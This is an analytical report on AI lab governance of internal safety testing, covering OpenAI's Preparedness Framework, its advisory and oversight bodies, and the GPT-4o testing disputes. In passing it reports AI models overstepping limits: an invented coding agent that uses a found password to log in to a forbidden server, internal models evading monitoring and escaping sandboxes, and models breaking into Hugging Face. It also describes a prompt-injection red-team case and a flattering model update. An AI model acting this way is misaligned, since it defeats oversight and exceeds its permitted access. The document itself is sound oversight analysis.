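# Authority and information-sharing for internal safety testing teams at AI labs

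## What internal safety testing teams do and where their findings go

An internal safety testing team is a group of employees who test their own company's large AI models for dangerous capabilities, weak safeguards or misbehaviour. A finding is a test result or observation that may call for a decision, and it can be a measured rate or a tester's judgement that something looks wrong. Someone else often decides whether to train the model further, restrict it, delay it or carry on, so the value of the testing depends on how findings reach that person. Outsiders see only parts of this process. Much of the public record concerns OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, because more people have written about it than about its competitors. This does not show that other companies do better or worse.

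### What the teams test, and when

Tests for dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could contribute to severe harm, for instance by guiding someone through making a biological weapon or by breaking into a computer network unaided. Testers want to know the most the model can do, so they may use a version that has not been trained to refuse requests. Tests of safeguards measure how much effort it takes to get round the measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters, monitoring, restricted access or further training. Tests for misbehaviour examine what the model does when nobody is trying to misuse it, such as whether it ignores an instruction, conceals a mistake or opens files that its task does not permit.

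Much of this work is red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model or its safeguards fail. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a typical target: an office assistant that can read and send email and has access to private company data. The red team checks whether the assistant will follow an attacker's hidden instructions and send the data out. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reconstructs the usual order of work from interviews with red teamers. The red teamers form a hypothesis about what could go wrong, design a way to provoke it, run the attacks and propose a remedy.

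A team finds only the harms it has decided to look for. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts, and concluded that these collections in effect determine what counts as harm. A test made of single questions can miss a risk that emerges only over a long conversation or in another language. One participant in the study by Ren and colleagues worked from a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would reproduce them, so the test did not cover anything outside the list.

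Teams can test a model during training, before internal deployment (use by the company's own staff or systems), before public release, and after release, when users run into failures that the testers missed. In January 2025, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, criticised how much weight developers gave to testing just before public release. The criticism covered many frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that set out how developers test for severe risks and respond to the results. Testing before release suits a product that endangers mainly its buyers. It doesn't address the risk that, before release, thieves copy the model from the company's servers, an employee misuses it, or it pursues an unintended goal while researchers are using it. A company can withdraw a model from customers and its own staff, but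 a trained model can be stolen even when nobody is using it. METR therefore asked developers to test models at least before widespread internal use.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025), a report on internal deployment, found that governance of such use "appears absent". By September 2026, there had been incidents in which internal models evaded monitoring, escaped sandboxes (closed test environments) and reached the open internet, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026).

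Elsewhere in the industry, red teaming often starts late even by the older standard. Ren and colleagues count eleven accounts in which it began only after developers had built the software, and four in which it came just before public release. A serious finding at that point means expensive rework. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, draws on 26 interviews and three public red-teaming events. According to the summary in the MacArthur Foundation's *Red Teaming for Public Interest AI*, one of its two main observations is that red teaming can work better on systems still in development than on finished ones.

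### The powers a team may hold

Every testing team can report findings, at least to its own manager. This power is more useful when the team can report in its own words to named people higher up. A team with advisory power can also recommend an action, which someone else can reject. A team with stop authority can halt a test, a training run or a release until someone has resolved the concern. A team may also have the power to check that a fix worked, which requires access to the repaired model, time to test it, and a rule that the matter stays open until the result is in.

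A team that has one of these powers does not necessarily have the others. It might be able to stop its own experiment but have no say over a release, or it might advise on the release but never see the model again after the developers change it. Companies that settle these matters do so through decision rights, which are written rules on who may make which decision and who may overrule it. For example, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to management, while at Anthropic one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy.

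Escalation means passing a finding to people with more authority, by a set route and within a set time. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which the chip maker NVIDIA promises to keep "the correct stakeholders" informed through consistent communication channels. This promise is too vague to count as escalation. It names no stakeholder and sets no deadline, so an engineer with bad news could not tell from it whom to call.

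The central question in *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) is whether a team can stop a training run or deployment or only advise against it. The paper asks each developer to name the person who can order a halt, and does not accept someone who can only recommend one or request a delay. That person also needs information, independence and time, since someone who learns of a training run only after it ends cannot stop it. The paper calls an authority that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact". Its argument relies on comparisons with other fields, not on observation inside AI companies. One comparison is with Toyota, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to halt the factory without fear of punishment.

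Testers see the risk they have measured but do not always see the downsides of delay, and people held responsible for every bad outcome may learn to refuse everything. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the surgeon who keeps his death rate low by turning away the sickest patients, and they want reviewers to judge how someone reached a decision instead of how it turned out. They also consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops. By that measure, an advisory team whose advice regularly changes plans could do better than a team that has a veto but is afraid to use it.

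### An invented example: three runs in ten

In this invented example, a company wants its engineers to start using a new coding agent, a model that writes and runs programs by itself. A tester asks the agent to repair a broken program and forbids it to touch a neighbouring server. The agent stays off the server in seven of ten runs, but in the other three it finds a password in an old file, logs in to the server and copies a working version of the program.

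Three of the ten runs are enough to establish that the agent does this, but they give only a rough estimate of how often. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. The tester therefore records not only the ratio but also the model version, the exact wording of the ban and her own view that the wording was unambiguous, and she attaches the logs of all ten runs.

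Her team lead recommends that the company hold the agent back until developers have retrained it and security staff have removed the stored passwords. Under the company's decision rights, the head of research makes this decision, and the escalation rule gives the team lead two working days to reach him. He accepts half of the advice and lets engineers use the agent at once, but without network access, while the developers retrain it. He records his reason, and the tester runs her test again on the new version before anyone restores the network connection.

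Several groups have a use for the same result, and a single memo will hardly serve them all.

| Who receives the finding | What they need it for |
|---|---|
| Model developers | To reproduce the failure and look for its cause in the training; they need the full logs and the exact instructions |
| Security staff | To close the route, change the password and search for earlier log-ins of the same kind; they need the finding within hours |
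| Product managers | To decide what permissions a customer version may have, and to make room in the schedule for repairs |
| Executives | To accept or refuse the risk that remains; they need a plain account of what could happen, how sure the testers are and what a delay would cost |
| The board | To judge whether management follows its own rules; it needs the pattern across cases, including warnings that managers overruled |

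### Five points at which the finding can be lost

The tester might never record what she saw, because three odd runs at the end of a long day are easy to blame on a faulty test set-up. There can also be a legal reason not to write it down. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that if a review shows a company knew of a potential harm and did not respond appropriately, the review may help to establish negligence in court. The paper is about outside reviewers, but an internal memo could create the same exposure. To counter this, Rosenbacke and colleagues would require the company to record, before it acts, who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision, who made it and whether anyone could still reverse it. The company would add the outcome later.

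A tester may also record a finding that nobody passes on. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examines people who reported wrongdoing in other industries. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act each appeared in 40 to 80 per cent of the cases. Everyone studied did eventually speak up, so the study cannot show how many others stayed silent for the same reasons. A finding can also stall when nobody is afraid, because each person assumes someone else is handling it. Some product managers in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), mostly at larger and more specialised organisations, took no action on responsible AI because they believed other teams were dealing with it.

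The right person can receive a finding and still not understand it. The head of research might read "three in ten" as a pass mark of 70 per cent, or dismiss it as a small sample. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, reports that technical staff often lack training in explaining test results to managers and compliance staff, who in turn struggle to turn policy into instructions that an engineer can use. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes engineers who, when given a tool for measuring fairness, wanted to know whether the threshold was 80 or 85 per cent, though often there was no clear answer.

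Understanding a result does not oblige anyone to act on it. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said that audited organisations had not carried out at least some of their recommendations. A reasoned refusal is still a decision, as when the head of research in the invented case rejects half of the advice. A finding is lost when nobody decides whether to act on it. Sometimes people want to act but cannot see how. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 practitioners who build products on language models, mostly other companies' models. They found teams that had plenty of test data but could not tell whether a failure came from the prompt, the document retrieval system or the model itself.

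The remaining loss comes after the repair, when everyone believes the problem is fixed. A manager in the study by Ren and colleagues told red teamers not to bother with attacks already documented online, since the engineers would have fixed those. Confirming that takes a retest, and a short one is weak evidence. If retraining had cut the agent's rate of forbidden log-ins from 30 to 10 per cent, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance that ten new runs would all be clean. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate has fallen below 1 per cent, the tester needs roughly 300 clean runs in a row. She should also vary the task, because the agent may have learned only to leave that one server alone.

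### What testers and ethics staff report about their standing

The interview research mainly covers people who work on bias, privacy and harmful content. It applies only by analogy to teams that test frontier models for cyber or biological dangers, though both groups report unwelcome findings to people who are trying to meet a launch date.

Deng and colleagues give the widest view, covering studies up to August 2025. They see real progress since the early studies, which describe volunteers who improvised. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated posts, routine tests and documentation that counts towards some employees' performance targets. Yet more than 120 of the 161 papers mention that companies often give this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams are understaffed, work to timetables that product groups set, and meet resistance from leadership when their advice would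 cost money or delay a launch. The 120 figure counts papers, not companies, and most of the papers rely on interviews, so it reflects what staff say about their employers more than what researchers observed. Five of the nine authors were at Microsoft.

The study closest to safety testing is by Ren and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people in China, including red teamers inside technology companies, contractors and university researchers. One contractor recalled that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the blue team, the defenders, had better win. Another had helped show that attackers could pause the sensors behind a weather-prediction system, and angry leaders then ordered the attacks to stop. The red teams were small and often junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. The study can show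 that such pressure occurs but not how common it is, because it had few interviews and more than half of the participants had been doing the work for less than a year.

Resistance can start well below the leadership. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) set out to improve the templates and checklists of one technology organisation, but found that its developers' reluctance to engage with them at all was the more pressing problem.

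Much of this was already visible in 2023. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Many of the others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The ethics staff's coworkers were generally friendly to the work, but the ethics staff had no authority to require changes before a launch, and product managers controlled the time and money that any repair would need. The ethics staff got results by persuading people they knew, and a reorganisation could end those relationships (one intern had three bosses in three months). A man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left that work because he expected to find a fault just before a launch and have to tell the team to pull the product, with no protection if he did.

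## OpenAI's advisory group and who can overrule it

At OpenAI, the results of internal safety tests go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a panel of company leaders that reviews them and makes recommendations. The chief executive can reject a recommendation, and the board of directors can reverse that decision. OpenAI announced this arrangement in December 2023. Before that, it relied on a review body it shared with Microsoft, its largest investor, and Microsoft reportedly bypassed that body at least once.

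### The board shared with Microsoft

The two companies called the shared body the Deployment Safety Board. According to the AI safety policies Microsoft published in October 2023, they set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability thresholds. If a model crossed a threshold, the board had to review it before its first release or a later deployment.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on users in India through the Bing search engine. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker, which reported that the users did not know, the joint board had not cleared the test, and OpenAI had advised Microsoft against it. If so, the fault would lie mainly with Microsoft. OpenAI's directors, however, complained that Sam Altman, the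 chief executive, had not told them about the test. Windows Central reports that Altman was in attendance but did not share the information, and that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that the India test was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman for a few days in November 2023.

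Accounts also differ on what the joint board had approved. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the joint board had cleared three contested additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found approval for only one. Outsiders cannot check her count without the joint board's records.

Sworn evidence followed in 2026, at the Oakland trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a charity to a profit-making business. In recorded testimony, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman was at times deceptive (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*). She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board, and she answered "no" when a lawyer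 asked whether she believed he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*).

Murati testified under penalty of perjury about what Altman told her directly, but she also runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab. Her account is therefore good evidence of what he said and weaker evidence of what he knew or intended. The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* recorded, but those claims concerned OpenAI's turn to profit, so the outcome does not help in assessing Murati's account. Another witness, the former employee Rosie Campbell, testified about the India test. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she conceded that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI, as TechCrunch reported.

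In both episodes, the dispute was about whether a model had to go to the board at all. A review body with full power to approve or refuse releases can still have no effect if someone else decides which releases it sees.

### From test result to recommendation

In 2023, a month after Altman's dismissal and return, OpenAI published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, as a beta. The framework made one unit, the Preparedness team, responsible for reporting. The team was to summarise the latest evidence, collect proposed safeguards from the company's other safety, security and policy teams, recommend changes, run safety drills and help arrange outside audits.

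In the same document, OpenAI created the SAG, with members from across the company. According to Tong's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, the group would review the safety reports and send them to both the executives and the board. The executives would make the decisions, and the board could reverse those decisions.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), covers three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model has High capability if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It has Critical capability if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat, for example by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological weapon. OpenAI defines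 severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Before OpenAI deploys a model that the framework covers, staff run automated tests on it. They submit a Capabilities Report to the SAG with the results and any observations that should affect how they are interpreted. OpenAI no longer specifies who writes the report. The Preparedness team had that job in 2023, but the 2025 text does not mention the team.

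After reading the report, the SAG can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold and recommend safeguards, or conclude that it has not and recommend no further action. It can also ask for what OpenAI calls a deep dive, such as red teaming by human experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by outsiders. OpenAI describes the automated tests as proxies and wants the SAG to make a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how reliable the tests were.

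If a model has crossed a threshold, staff also prepare a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguard against each, how well that safeguard works, the remaining risk, and any important gaps in the information. The framework again does not name an author. The SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. It has instructions to keep its demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk.

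The Safety Advisory Group sends every recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The leadership makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. It can also decide without the group. The framework states that the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot block a decision by withholding its advice.

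| Who | What they may do under the April 2025 framework | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Staff who run the tests | Report results and observations to the SAG | No power to hold a release |
| SAG | Judge capabilities and safeguards, request more tests, recommend conditions for deployment | Leadership can reject the advice or decide without it |
| Chief executive or delegate | Make the final decision and accept the remaining risk | The board can reverse it |
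| Safety and Security Committee of the board | Review decisions and require reports from leadership | Depends largely on what leadership supplies |
| Board | Reverse a decision or order a different course | Acts "where necessary", with no fixed trigger |
| Any employee | Request a summary of the results and the SAG's recommendation, and report breaches of the framework | OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information |

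The SAG makes some decisions itself. It approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm and determine what the testers look for. It also decides whether a model falls under the framework when this is unclear. This second power partly addresses the problem in Murati's testimony, because the reviewers now decide whether a model needs a review, but the leadership can still go ahead without them.

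The leadership also appoints the SAG's members and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Members serve for one year, and the leadership may reappoint them. A member who opposes a popular launch may therefore need the same executives to grant another term a few months later. The framework sets a route for findings and has a fast track for urgent risks, but it is not a complete escalation procedure because it sets no deadline for any step between the test and the decision.

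This route is also narrow. Suppose the coding agent from the earlier invented example, which logged in to a forbidden server in three of ten runs, belonged to OpenAI. The framework covers an agent that only employees use if it substantially advances what OpenAI's models can do. If the agent also had High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI would require safeguards against misbehaviour before large-scale internal use, and the three log-ins would be evidence that those safeguards were too weak. If the agent fell short of High in every area, the framework would not require a Safeguards Report. The tester could still record the log-ins as an observation in the Capabilities Report, but the SAG could properly conclude that the agent had crossed no threshold and recommend nothing.

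At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The rule does not give testers the right to call the halt. Someone must first determine that the model has reached the threshold, and the leadership makes the final decision on that advice. The leadership also makes the final decision on management's changes to the framework, after a recommendation from the SAG.

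### What the board's committee can do

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. At first it could only advise. Carrier Management (2024) reported that it would make recommendations to the full board on safety and security, and that its leaders included the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Chief executive Sam Altman was also a member, so the committee's first task, reviewing the company's safety practices, involved him in reviewing his own management. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the SSC would become an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left the committee, and it gained the authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

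In a February update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said that the SAG makes recommendations to the leadership and the SSC oversees major model releases. The new Preparedness Framework, published two months later, does not mention the SSC's authority to delay a release. It allows the SSC to review decisions and demand information, and gives the board the power to reverse decisions.

The flow of information also changed. In 2023 the SAG was supposed to send its reports to the board as well as to the executives. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG advises the leadership, and the SSC gets "visibility into processes" and whatever reports it requires from the leadership. The framework does not oblige anyone to tell the SSC that the chief executive has rejected a recommendation, so the SSC may not know to ask for the papers.

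The committee's position became stronger in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, under the control of a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to oppose the change on certain conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, summarises the conditions. Only the non-profit appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company may consider only its mission when making decisions on safety and security. The SSC oversees those decisions for the non-profit and can require measures to reduce risk, including halting a model's release even if OpenAI's own thresholds would permit it.

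This is stop authority, held by people who do not run the company day to day. The explicit power to halt applies to releases. For a training run or a model that only employees use, the committee would have to rely on its more general power to require safeguards.

The duty to consider only the mission can be hard to apply. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, and an executive who wants to release a model can sincerely argue that people will benefit from it. The duty rules out arguments based on quarterly revenue, but it provides no way to weigh a risk of misuse against the medical research that the same model might speed up.

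The committee's power also needs to work in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues say that an authority nobody has used or tested is a mere claim. They would want to know of a time when the SSC had used its power, or at least rehearsed using it. Not For Private Gain has set out what it thinks OpenAI's forthcoming report on the restructuring should contain to let the public and the attorneys general judge whether the company is keeping to the terms.

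### New documents in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new laws in California and the European Union. It sets a lower bar for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework, counting a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes a billion dollars in damage. It also covers harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. In some cases it applies to internal use where a model might get around human oversight, so it could cover a finding, such as the forbidden log-ins, that the older framework might miss.

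The new document's short section on responsibilities assigns duties to companies. OpenAI's American operating company is responsible for complying with the Californian law, and OpenAI Ireland for complying with the European code of practice. The directors of OpenAI Ireland oversee severe risks for European purposes. The section refers readers to the Preparedness Framework appendix that contains the no-filibuster rule for details of who decides on a deployment. The new document therefore does not change the balance of power between the SAG and the chief executive. OpenAI (2026) confirmed this when it published the document, calling the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

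OpenAI names more people who have a role in changing the document. The SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and the executive leadership can each propose an update, and the legal department manages the process. Important changes go to the SSC and the Irish board "for oversight", which does not require either body to approve them. OpenAI has 30 days to publish the changes and its reasons for them.

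On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the rewrite to two causes. OpenAI models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing, and a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in the 2025 version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework in *Path to Astra*.

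OpenAI does not appear to have released a rewritten framework by mid-November, but on 18 November it described its current practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI says a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. The company has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This partly addresses METR's criticism that developers tested too late, since employees should no longer get a model that nobody has reviewed.

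The published description is less clear about who carries out the reviews. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC, whereas the 2025 framework requires the SAG to assess every deployment within scope. The description is a blog post and does not replace the policy, and its looser wording may only mean that not every small internal decision needs a panel of senior leaders. But if the new framework used the same wording, someone would have to decide which determinations the SAG sees, which would again raise the earlier question about the Deployment Safety Board.

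### Should the advisers be able to stop a release?

The argument for keeping the SAG advisory begins with the uncertainty of the tests. Ten runs of the coding agent give only a rough idea of how often it misbehaves, and a laboratory exercise is only indirect evidence of what a criminal could do with a model. Someone has to combine such results with other evidence, decide how much risk is acceptable, and consider how a delay would affect others, such as companies that want to use the model to find and repair flaws in their own software. A group that looks only at severe risks is poorly placed to make that judgment.

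The other part of the argument is that the board, a court or the public knows whom to blame when the chief executive makes the decision. Giving a panel a veto over releases lets the chief executive say that safety is the panel's business, and the panel may become as over-cautious as the surgeon Rosenbacke and colleagues describe.

Because the tests are uncertain, somebody should weigh their results, but the SAG already does this, with members from across the company and the right to consult outside experts. The uncertainty does not show that the person responsible for the company's growth should make the final decision. And an executive is accountable only if others learn that he overruled his advisers. OpenAI promises to document the SAG's recommendation and reasoning, which employees can ask to see in summary, and to publish its reasons for major deployments. But it does not promise to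 record or publish the chief executive's reasons for rejecting the SAG's advice, so an outsider reading the published explanation might never learn of the disagreement.

Critics of giving the group only advisory power point out that the people who decide also gain from a release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public in August 2026. The Preparedness Framework also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Executives would be making that last judgement while the company was losing customers to the competitor.

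The usual comparison is with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints. NASA officials challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission on the accident concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position to accommodate a major customer.

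Like testers who can only advise, the engineers had relevant knowledge but no power to stop the launch. If one of them had held a veto, the crew would probably have lived. But the commission also found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers had objected. A rule requiring every overruled objection to be reported to those officials might have been enough, without giving anyone a veto. The comparison also relies on hindsight. Judging how well a veto works requires knowing about the objections that turned out to be mistaken, and nobody investigates a safe launch in the same detail.

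OpenAI writes that, out of caution, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, and in autumn 2026 it held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that did not meet its safety standards. Executives with the final say do sometimes choose delay. But the public does not know how many SAG recommendations they rejected over the same period, so these cases are weak evidence of how they made their other decisions.

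A temporary hold would deal with much of the disagreement. The Safety Advisory Group could hold a release for a fixed number of days, and only the Safety and Security Committee could lift the hold early. The chief executive would still decide in ordinary cases, and the committee would hear about every serious dispute while there was still time to act. A mistaken hold on a release would cost a few days of sales. A mistaken hold on a training run would cost more because expensive computers would stand idle, so the time limit would have to be shorter. The committee already has the necessary authority over releases, but OpenAI has no rule that brings disputes to it automatically.

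Even a well-designed rule works only if people are willing to use it. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. In a letter they made public, they warned that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026), who supports whistleblowers in the industry, treats the case as proof that self-regulation is dangerous. That conclusion goes further than the public facts, which do not settle whether OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals. The researchers' warning could come true either way,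 because colleagues who do not know what they are allowed to share may keep quiet.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web repeated the story, then added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson, who told the site, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that OpenAI's research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Next Web admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

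The Financial Times and the company agree on more than the word "disbanded" suggests. Both say senior people are responsible for separate subjects, such as biological risk and cyber risk. The Financial Times reported that they sat within existing teams, while the company stressed that they shared one superior. Nobody appears to have lost a job in the change. It remains unclear whether the testers still work as one group, with a common plan and budget, or are connected only through Jain.

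The leadership of this work had changed repeatedly. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 as head of preparedness. About five months later he moved to a narrower job, studying the implications of AI systems that improve themselves. In July OpenAI also moved its safety work back into the research organisation, and Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, left. The Next Web also lists the departures of Chloé Bakalar, who led work on ethics, and Josh Achiam, the chief futurist. OpenAI had earlier dissolved two other safety teams, superalignment and AGI readiness.

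These changes also matter for the written rules, because the head of preparedness is among those who may propose amendments to the May 2026 governance framework. Within about two months, the holder of that post had moved to other work. A formal right attached to a post is better than informal influence, which can disappear in a reorganisation, as the ethics staff interviewed by Ali and colleagues found. But the right is of little use while the post is empty or its duties are uncertain.

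Under the 2025 framework, the SAG assessed whether a model had crossed a threshold and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision. The Preparedness team had no formal power to do either, so The Next Web overstates the team's authority when it argues that under the old structure a named team "owned" the decision on whether a model had reached a critical threshold. If OpenAI lost anything in the change, it was a group that could collect evidence across subjects and argue for it.

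### Separate testers or testers within development teams

A separate team can consider how risks combine. OpenAI's framework shows why this is useful. A model with strong cyber skills that could also work alone for long periods might disable the monitoring the company relies on to detect every other risk. Specialists in cyber and autonomous behaviour might each find such a model acceptable within their own field. A separate team also gives the board and regulators someone to question, and its members do not depend on the launch manager for promotion.

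Distance from the developers can also help people question shared assumptions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported. A separate team might have made the same mistake, but its job would have been to ask what would happen if the estimate was wrong.

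The argument for placing testers within development teams is that they can work faster and know more about the models. The Next Web notes that a central safety team can end up collecting warnings that nobody acts on, and that security departments elsewhere have moved specialists closer to engineers for this reason. A tester who works beside the developers hears about a new model months before its release. She can learn why it fails, help fix it and rerun the test the same week. The red teams that Ren and colleagues studied often arrived only after the software was finished.

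The danger is that she will come to treat the team's deadline as her own. If the head of a development team also sets her pay and decides what she works on, a finding that delays the launch is a problem for both of them. The interview research in the previous section gives reason to expect this, though only by analogy.

Events in the month after the reorganisation are only weak evidence of its effect. In early August OpenAI slowed work on Astra over its cyber capabilities, so the company could still restrain itself under the new arrangement. But OpenAI had not said who made that decision, and The Next Web concedes that the order of events does not prove a connection in either direction. The staff may also have relied on tests the old team had designed.

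A company can have testers work with developers every day and still let the head of safety set their pay and priorities. OpenAI described something close to this in its denial, saying that every subject leader reports to Jain. This arrangement protects a finding only if the head of safety can take it to the SAG without the development manager's consent, and OpenAI has not published a rule allowing that. Jain's independence also matters because OpenAI moved safety into research in July, and a head of safety who answers to the people developing the models faces the same pressure as a tester who does.

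## GPT-4o, a week of testing in 2024 and testers' doubts in 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and it became ChatGPT's default model. Two of the company's decisions about it led to disputes over safety testing. Before the launch, staff complained that they had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update even though some of its expert testers felt that something was off. The company withdrew the update within days because it flattered users.

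### The week of tests in May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, which was then about five months old. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May and that some members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet it. The newspaper's sources were three people who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and one source complained that the company had planned the party without knowing whether the model was safe to release.

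A member of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, defended the tests. He said a week had been enough to complete them, though he admitted the timing was "squeezed". He had anticipated the problem in April and agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the SAG that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

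OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for staff. OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work on them, and promised to allow more time in future.

Nobody disputes that the tests took a week. The staff who complained expected the model to pass, and the Post reported no dangerous capability that the testers had missed, so the episode is evidence about the process, not the model. The fallback plan was sensible because it let the company keep its launch date even after a bad result, which made it easier for testers to report one. But it would have worked best for a clear failure. A puzzling result might have needed another week of experiments and a careful reading by the SAG, and the schedule left no time for either.

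### Shorter tests in 2025

Nine months after OpenAI promised more time, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups now had only days to evaluate new models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months before its release in 2023. Outsource Accelerator's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* quotes a person testing o3, the next model due for release, who called the new pace "a recipe for disaster".

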